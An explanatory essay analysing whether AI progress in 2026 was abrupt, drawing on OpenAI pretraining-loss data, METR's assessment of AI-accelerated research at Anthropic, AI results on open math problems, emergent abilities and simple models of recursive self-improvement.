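OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, measured as log-perplexity. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, equivalent to 2.5 continuations. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 continuations, began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

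Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that models improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then improved hugely up to GPT-6.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

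Nine months at the new rate would lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. If the whole fall counts as one jump, the discontinuity is about four and a half years, after subtracting the nine months. This is the sharpest change in any of these records.

The change may partly be a return to an earlier trend. The forum writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had a compute overhang (chips already available for a larger run). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation.

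The older figures are compatible with this explanation. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released no more than about a year apart. If it had kept falling by 0.08 a year, it would have reached 0.76 in early 2025. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, and scaling laws predict smaller gains as loss approaches its floor, but the calculation shows that the size of any discontinuity depends heavily on whether the flat years count as the normal rate of progress or as a delay. Under AI Impacts' method, a drop that only returned loss to its earlier trend would not count as a discontinuity.

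The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports this concern but doubts it. OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have made progress in the flat years look slower than it was. It couldn't explain a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

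With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got a score of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably had not trained its model on OpenAI's private code, so a model can reach that level without seeing similar code from the same company. The result doesn't rule out an artifact in the lower scores that followed.

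Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect much of what has made AI more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own table lists the scores as 129 and 147. Either way, the gap equals at least three years of progress at the pre-reasoning rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, loss began to fall seven times as fast, but the ECI barely changed pace at first. From December 2025 to June 2026, the record score rose at about 15 points a year, close to its usual 14.

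### The step at Claude Mythos

Anthropic's progress can look like a jump or a steeper trend, depending on which models are included. In 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and compared its models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The public models alone can be read as showing one step up at Claude Mythos, which first appeared in early 2026, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this a valid reading of the public data but says it fails once the unreleased models are included.

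Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR had scores for three unreleased models, all better than anything the public had seen. Including these scores, METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

The scores could also reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. The forum writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the scores quite well. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, so Anthropic may have made a gain from size that it can't repeat every few months. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in slope afterwards, but there are too few models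 to tell how much of the rise came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

Public releases can show a sudden jump even when progress inside the company is steady. METR's faster trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 15. Suppose Anthropic improved its models steadily at the faster rate but released nothing for six months. The next public model would be 14.5 points better than the last, which is nearly a year of progress at the old rate.

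Anthropic's rise also exaggerates the change in the field as a whole, because the company started from behind. Naam makes this point, and Epoch AI's scores support it. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 was 5.6 points below GPT-5. Anthropic's best model was 3.1 points below the record by November and 1.2 below by February 2026, and Fable 5 took the lead in June. Over those ten months Anthropic's best public score rose at 21 points a year, while the overall record rose at 15. A company that is catching up can learn from what its rivals have already shown to be possible, and it can't keep closing the gap once it leads.

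Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Scales without a natural unit

The height of a building has a natural unit, but the ability of an AI system does not. To put models on one scale, Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a formula from educational testing:

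chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 and a model's ability starts equal to the problem's difficulty, then rises to one unit above it, then to two. Its chance of success goes from 50% to 73% to 88%. The two steps are equal in units of ability, but the gain in percentage points falls from 23 to 15. Whether progress is steady or slowing therefore depends on the scale used, and no fact about the model makes one scale the right one.

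Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, the same values they have on the ECI. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Nobody knows whether going from 160 to 170 takes as much added ability as going from 130 to 140, or has as much effect on the world.

Time horizons seem more concrete because hours mean something outside the test. But the trend is straight only when METR plots it in doublings. In hours, the curve keeps getting steeper, and the last doubling, to 27 hours, added more than all the earlier ones together. Epoch AI took the logarithm because it makes the trend roughly linear. That is sensible for forecasting, but it means the straight line is partly a result of the choice of scale.

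Nobody knows the lowest pretraining loss a model could reach, because nobody knows how much of OpenAI's code is unpredictable in principle. If this floor is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was 37% of the possible reduction; if it is 0.7, the fall was 71%. OpenAI expects that as loss nears the floor, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence, so the loss curve could flatten while AI advanced faster than ever.

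Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is limited evidence of a general speed-up, because both draw heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and developers train their models on similar tasks. If that training raises scores on both measures more than it raises ability elsewhere, both will show the same speed-up because of it.

Stretching the scale can't change which of two models scored higher, or how long others took to catch up. On the ECI, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. The first model without reasoning training to pass it in Epoch AI's record series was GPT-4.5, five and a half months later, in February 2025. By comparison, it took 41 years for a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* to appear.

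## How can a smooth trend produce a sudden ability?

AI can improve at a steady pace and still become able to do something quite suddenly, because many tasks only count as done if every part is right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a system gets each step right with probability *p*. Its chance of completing the task is:

*p*^50

The last column of this table gives the length of task that the system would complete half the time.

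| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

As an engineer's error count falls from one step in ten to one in a hundred, a customer who only tries the whole 50-step task sees the system go from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. The change still takes time. If the error rate starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of success rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and then 53% over three years.

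When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a system can manage. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, as it would if the error rate per step were halving that often. At that pace, the rise in success rate from 0.5% to 53% would take about 11 months.

This calculation assumes that a system can't recover from a mistake. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that one mistake anywhere destroys a proof, so an AI that can write long proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors. A system that gets one step in ten wrong but catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 1%. Learning to correct its mistakes would therefore raise its success rate on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%, even if it got no better at the steps themselves.

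### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. Models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then do much better, according to their definition as quoted in *Emergence* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples. Wei and colleagues added that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). If so, a smooth scaling law for pretraining loss is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

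In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rule created many of these jumps. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and successive models get each digit right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. Their exact-match scores are about 3%, 33% and 77%. Accuracy per digit rises by 30 points and then 15, while the exact-match score rises by 30 points and then 44. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that underlying measures, such as the probability a model gives to each piece of the right answer, follow a smooth and predictable curve.

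This explains many jumps, but they still matter. A bank needs every digit of an account number to be right, so it cares about exact match. A forecaster should watch the accuracy per digit, which is easier to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore weakened the claim that new abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that they appear suddenly.

Researchers have since tried to predict sudden abilities. An ordinary test can't distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from one in 1,000, since both look like zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024), Hu and colleagues therefore let small models attempt each problem repeatedly until they succeeded, which made even a tiny success rate measurable. They then extrapolated these rates to a model with 2.4 billion weights, and predicted its score at writing code to within 0.05% before they trained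 it.

Snell and colleagues tried a different method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on the task itself, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without any. They tested this on four standard benchmarks, including school mathematics, and in some cases correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is about seven months' warning.

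Scores on multiple-choice tests turned out to be harder to predict. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues studied 12 such tests in 2024 and found that a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will choose it if three wrong answers have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%. Small models are a poor guide to which wrong answers a larger model will give a high probability.

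*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) argues that forecasts are possible even for individual training runs, with calibrated margins of error. But a forecaster still has to know which ability to look for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says that language models' general improvement is highly predictable, but that which abilities appear, and when, is highly unpredictable. The 2024 studies reduced that unpredictability for abilities that already had a test.

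### Mathematics in 2026

For years, AI's progress in mathematics looked like a student's progress through school. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a set of simple word problems on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023 the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, and in 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI at about the level of a contest problem.

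Then AI began to solve famous open problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how, in May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems.

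In September OpenAI settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that, in the standard equations for fluid flow, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In October the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, after a model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The manuscripts included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

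General measures of AI didn't show a break on this scale. From December 2025 to June 2026, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at close to its usual pace, and METR's time horizon kept doubling every few months. But OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall much faster in early 2026, and OpenAI reports a "step change" in the model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The model itself is therefore probably part of why the results seemed sudden, but several other things made them look more sudden than the progress behind them.

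An open problem is, by definition, one that people have failed to solve, so an AI slightly worse than the best mathematicians could solve thousands of textbook problems and no open ones. Once it became slightly better, or just more persistent, it could start on a backlog built up over decades. Scores can also jump on tests whose problems are all about equally hard. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and its Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

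The same improvement can go unnoticed on short tasks. If reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, success on a three-step task rises only from 97% to 99.7%, while success on a 500-step task rises from 0.7% to 61%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes a similar pattern in a later Anthropic model, which was not appreciably better than its sibling Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but was the one to use for long or very difficult work.

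Companies also began to search much harder. If one attempt has a probability *q* of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With 10,000 attempts, raising *q* from one in a million to one in 10,000 raises the chance of at least one success from 1% to 63%. Making many attempts works in mathematics because a computer can pick out the one correct proof from thousands of failures.

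Models that people already had could produce some of the 2026 results. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the unit-distance result. After the August announcement, two existing models proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz calls this a "proofs overhang". The ability was already there, but nobody saw it until someone asked the right question.

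OpenAI also put in far more effort in September than in August. The ten August solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said at the time that the company had tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on each. For Navier–Stokes, it used about 10,000 agents at once, which found the proof after 88 hours and 130 billion tokens. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, so OpenAI spent over a thousand times as much on this one problem as on all ten August solutions. The difference between the two months' results is therefore better evidence of how much OpenAI was willing to spend than of how much its model had improved.

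People had also done much of the work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method of building a solution from an infinite series of layers. By 2023 they had used it to make a related set of equations break down, but only by applying a force to the fluid that was too irregular for the prize problem. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. To outsiders, a 90-year-old problem seemed to be solved in four days, but specialists had for years watched researchers get closer to a solution.

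### Will AI research go the same way?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon get as good at AI research as it has at proofs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that solving well-defined problems is even more useful in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new field such as topology matters more to them than most individual theorems. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use the answer without a theory of why the change works. An AI that tried thousands of modest ideas would be extremely valuable to such a company.

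Patel thinks even the transformer might have been found this way. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to carry information across long sequences. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

The comparison's weak point is that a computer can check a proof, but no program can certify that a line of research is worth two years' work. One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague aim into a measure that AI can't game. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that machine learning already has such measures. A company can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods developed for one purpose often help with others.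 For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

This is a good answer for research that improves a known kind of model. It is weaker for a new kind, which may do badly on existing measures at first. Patel gives an example from astronomy in *Terence Tao*. Copernicus's Sun-centered model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centered one. A researcher who kept only ideas that improved the predictions would have rejected Copernicus's model. An automated search that keeps only changes that lower pretraining loss could reject a brain-like learning algorithm for the same reason.

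Toby Ord sees a similar limit in mathematics. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe, so even an AI that could prove any of them in a microsecond would need to know which to try. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord finds very little evidence that AI can choose good questions or open up new fields, and sees no good benchmark or reward for training it to do so. He doesn't rule out that AI will learn this quickly. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to choose good questions or open up new fields, and that companies may be able to improve their models a great deal without this ability too.

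Checking also takes much more time and computing power in AI research. Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into a suitable language and checking it by computer took 17 hours. A company may need a data center for weeks to test whether a new training method works at full scale. It can test thousands of ideas on small models, but some that work there will fail on large ones. The number of attempts, *N*, is therefore much smaller at full scale.

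OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one success of each kind, and the successes were independent, agents would complete it about 7% of the time. If their success rate rose to 90% for each kind of task, they would complete it about 73% of the time. AI research could therefore speed up abruptly as the weakest skills catch up, even though OpenAI has so far measured a steady rise.

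Success in mathematics may also be a poor predictor of success in other work. Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be general AI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and he was right. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more optimistic that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but expects models to do worse on work unlike their training.

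### Reaching the next island

Smooth progress in AI could also have sudden effects on the world. AI Impacts compares this to boats that gradually improve until one can reach the next island. AI might similarly cross a threshold in its economic value, or in its ability to take over the world.

AI Impacts replies that if people know about a threshold, they will spend up to what crossing it is worth, as in its example of the faster gun. Suppose trade with the island would be worth $1 million a year. Someone will build a boat as soon as it costs slightly less than that, perhaps $950,000 a year, and make a profit of $50,000. As boats get cheaper, the profit might rise to $200,000 and then $500,000. The wealth from the crossing therefore grows gradually, even though the first crossing is sudden.

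The Navier–Stokes proof partly fits this. OpenAI spent several million dollars solving a problem with a $1 million prize, which it doesn't intend to claim. It presumably valued the demonstration more than the prize, and paid to cross the threshold while doing so was still expensive. Its results a month later, in October, took an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution.

The reply assumes that people know the island is there, but physicists learned that nuclear weapons were possible only a few years before the first ones existed. It also assumes that extra money can buy the missing range, and money might not be enough if an AI lacks a basic idea. The reply is weaker for power than for trade, because cheaper boats next year won't help the other crews if the first to land can keep them off the island.

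Human ability is the most obvious threshold for AI. An employer has little use for a machine that is slightly worse than a person at the same price, but a slightly better one could replace the person. Since people do nearly all intellectual work, AI's value could change enormously when it overtakes them, even if nothing special happens to the AI at that point. AI Impacts responds that people vary in skill, so "human level" is a range. The gap between person and machine also varies by task, and the two can often share the work.

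How abrupt this would be depends on how fast AI crosses the range. If skill in a profession follows a bell curve, an AI that is two standard deviations below average is better than about 2% of the people in it. Each further standard deviation raises that share, to 16%, 50%, 84% and then 98%. The change would be gradual if it took 20 years and very abrupt if it took a few months. Chess programs took decades. Grace found that they gained 50 Elo points a year, and at that rate, going from an ordinary club player, at about 1,500, to a world champion, at about 2,850, would take 27 years. In mathematics, AI took about five years to go from the level of a schoolchild to solving problems that no mathematician had solved, and it covered the part of that range above contest problems in less than a year.

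A company can copy an AI but not a human worker. Once a model is good enough for a job, so is every copy, and the company could run copies on all the chips it has. AI Impacts points out that this is true of any software, and that a new program usually replaces one only slightly worse. Copying therefore makes an existing jump larger but doesn't create one. A slightly better model can still have a large effect if the improvement lets an employer stop checking its work, because the number of human checkers then no longer limits how many copies can run.

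## Could AI that does AI research make the change abrupt?

AI research is also a job, and the companies that build AI are the keenest buyers of a model that can do it. If each model speeds up the work that produces the next one, progress becomes self-reinforcing. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, another early AI theorist, considered what shape this growth might take. According to Genewein and colleagues, this was the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing.

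Good's loop begins with a machine that is already better than everyone, but a weaker version can begin much sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can help with any of these before it can do all of them. For example, a model that writes a researcher's code gives the researcher time for another experiment.

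AI Impacts doesn't count such a loop as a discontinuity, since it makes the path of progress steeper without a leap above it.

### The arithmetic of the loop

In a simple model where the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, how steep AI progress gets depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much with it.

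Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of the software needs more new effort than the one before, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). But the software also supplies the effort, and it is now twice as good, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few look like this:

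| *r* | First five doublings, in months | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | No limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 110 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 41 months |

When *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At 0.7, it takes about a third longer. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time.

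That can't literally happen, because no program can do an infinite amount of work on a fixed set of chips, so *r* must eventually fall. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S long before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows where it will bend for AI research.

Progress can speed up a lot before the bend. With *r* at 2, the first five doublings take 34 months, the next five take six months, and the five after that take one month. A forecaster who still assumed the first year's rate of one doubling a year would see that last month as a leap of almost five years, while one who updated the trend after every doubling would see only that each took 29% less time than the one before.

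The loop can also produce a burst of progress without *r* being above 1. Suppose *r* is 0.7, but AI multiplies the total research effort tenfold when it takes over from people. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and the next four take 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9. Five years of progress at the old rate would arrive in one year, which is abrupt enough for most purposes. After that the pace would keep dropping, and by the ninth doubling it would be slower than before AI took over. People who ask only whether an intelligence explosion is possible tend to miss this case.

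Nobody knows *r* well. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research group Forethought, estimated that *r* would be about 1.2 when AI takes over AI research, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range runs from a loop that dies out quickly to one more explosive than any in the table. They gave about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

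### Chips for experiments

The model assumes that research needs only thought, but AI research also needs experiments, which run on chips. If a company has a million AI systems doing research and the same data center as before, most of them will be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Suppose that doubling the amount of AI labor, with the chips unchanged, multiplies the speed of research by 2^*a* instead of by two. Each doubling of the software then takes this many times as long as the last:

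2^(1/*r* − *a*)

If *r* is 1.5 and chips don't matter, *a* is 1 and each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, which leads to an explosion. If labor and chips matter equally, *a* is one half and each doubling takes 12% longer than the one before, so the loop fades. With *a* at one half, the loop would speed up only if *r* were above 2, well above Davidson and Houlden's central figure.

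The usual reply is that better software also lets researchers do more with the same chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. This works if the experiments stay the same size, but the gain disappears if researchers can only trust tests on models close in size to the largest in use, and those models keep growing.

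In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labor can replace computing power in AI research. When they measured computing power in the ordinary way, labor seemed able to replace it quite easily. When they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the best current models, the two turned out to be complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The answer therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be, which the companies know much more about than outsiders do.

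Automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. If half of all experiments fail for foreseeable reasons, an AI that screened out all of those failures would double the useful output of the same chips. But that gain can happen only once, and running copies of the AI also takes chips. Chan and colleagues expect computing limits and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work to dampen the acceleration, but they still find at least some speed-up plausible.

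### METR inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, arguments about the loop relied mostly on models like these. METR then spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic and published an assessment in November. Its staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

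METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate partly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, which were rising 1.9 times as fast, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

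METR's staff had not expected the pace to double. Ideas get harder to find, and past progress had depended on ever more computing, so they thought a marked acceleration would probably require a marked increase in something else. They are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI is the obvious remaining candidate, and METR guesses that it accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

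What 80% of a doubling amounts to depends on how one divides it up. If the causes multiply together, AI's share is:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise take METR's estimates to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives factors of 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range.

The people doing the research report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because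 faster employees don't make a company equally faster.

The polls and the benchmarks can in fact both be right. If AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

When *f* is 55%, this comes to about 2. The company would then spend nine tenths of its time on the 45% of the work that AI does not do, such as waiting for training runs to finish. Making AI a hundred times as fast at its own part would raise the total only from 2 to 2.2. The next large gain would require AI to take over some of the remaining work.

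Code is a third source of evidence. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. For example, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code means twice the research. The argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. That may not be true, because models can write 200 lines where 40 would do. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

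### A late arrival?

Anthropic's speed-up can also be explained without a feedback loop. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that the field's roughly twofold speed-up in 2024 was mainly a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they had a speed-up of about the same size. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing the research, because coding agents were too weak then. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

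METR's figures partly support this. When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up only 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier rate may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, and it lists unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high. Its 80% figure is a judgment about October 2026, a year after the break.

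A late gain from reinforcement learning should put Anthropic's scores on a new straight line, about twice as steep as the old one, while a feedback loop should keep bending the line upwards. A year of scores is too little to tell which is happening, especially as a single jump at Claude Mythos fits part of the rise. nostalgebraist's account explains the public graph at least as well as METR's, but METR saw much more than the public graph, which makes it hard to choose between them.

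Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need more or less those figures to estimate *r* and the importance of chips. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could also serve as a roadmap for other companies that wanted to go faster.

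This is a reasonable motive, but it also suits a company about to sell its shares to the public. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledges that criticizing the cuts could affect its future access. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the published version was "missing too much". Much of the evidence was ambiguous, so even the full version might not have settled the question.

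METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or computing for experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. If the finding is right, it counts against the most pessimistic versions of the computing argument, in which research should already be stuck. It doesn't rule out chips becoming an obstacle at ten times the present pace.

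### From twice as fast to an explosion

Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

An extrapolation like this can easily produce extreme results. Suppose AI progress starts at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI makes what would once have been two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next takes six, and the one after that takes three. However many doublings follow, they all fit within 24 months of the start.

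The simple model shows how large *r* would have to be for this. If the pace doubles after every *n* doublings of the software, then:

*r* = *n* ÷ (*n* − 1)

If software efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, two years of progress is a ninefold gain, or about 3.2 doublings, which makes *r* about 1.5. That is above Davidson and Houlden's central estimate but well within their range, so the extrapolation isn't absurd.

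However, one doubling of the pace while people still do much of the work is weak evidence of what will happen after they stop. Some of the recent speed-up must come from AI taking over more of the research, and this source of acceleration runs out once AI does everything. A company could go from no AI help to full automation, speeding up all the way, and then find that *r* is 0.7.

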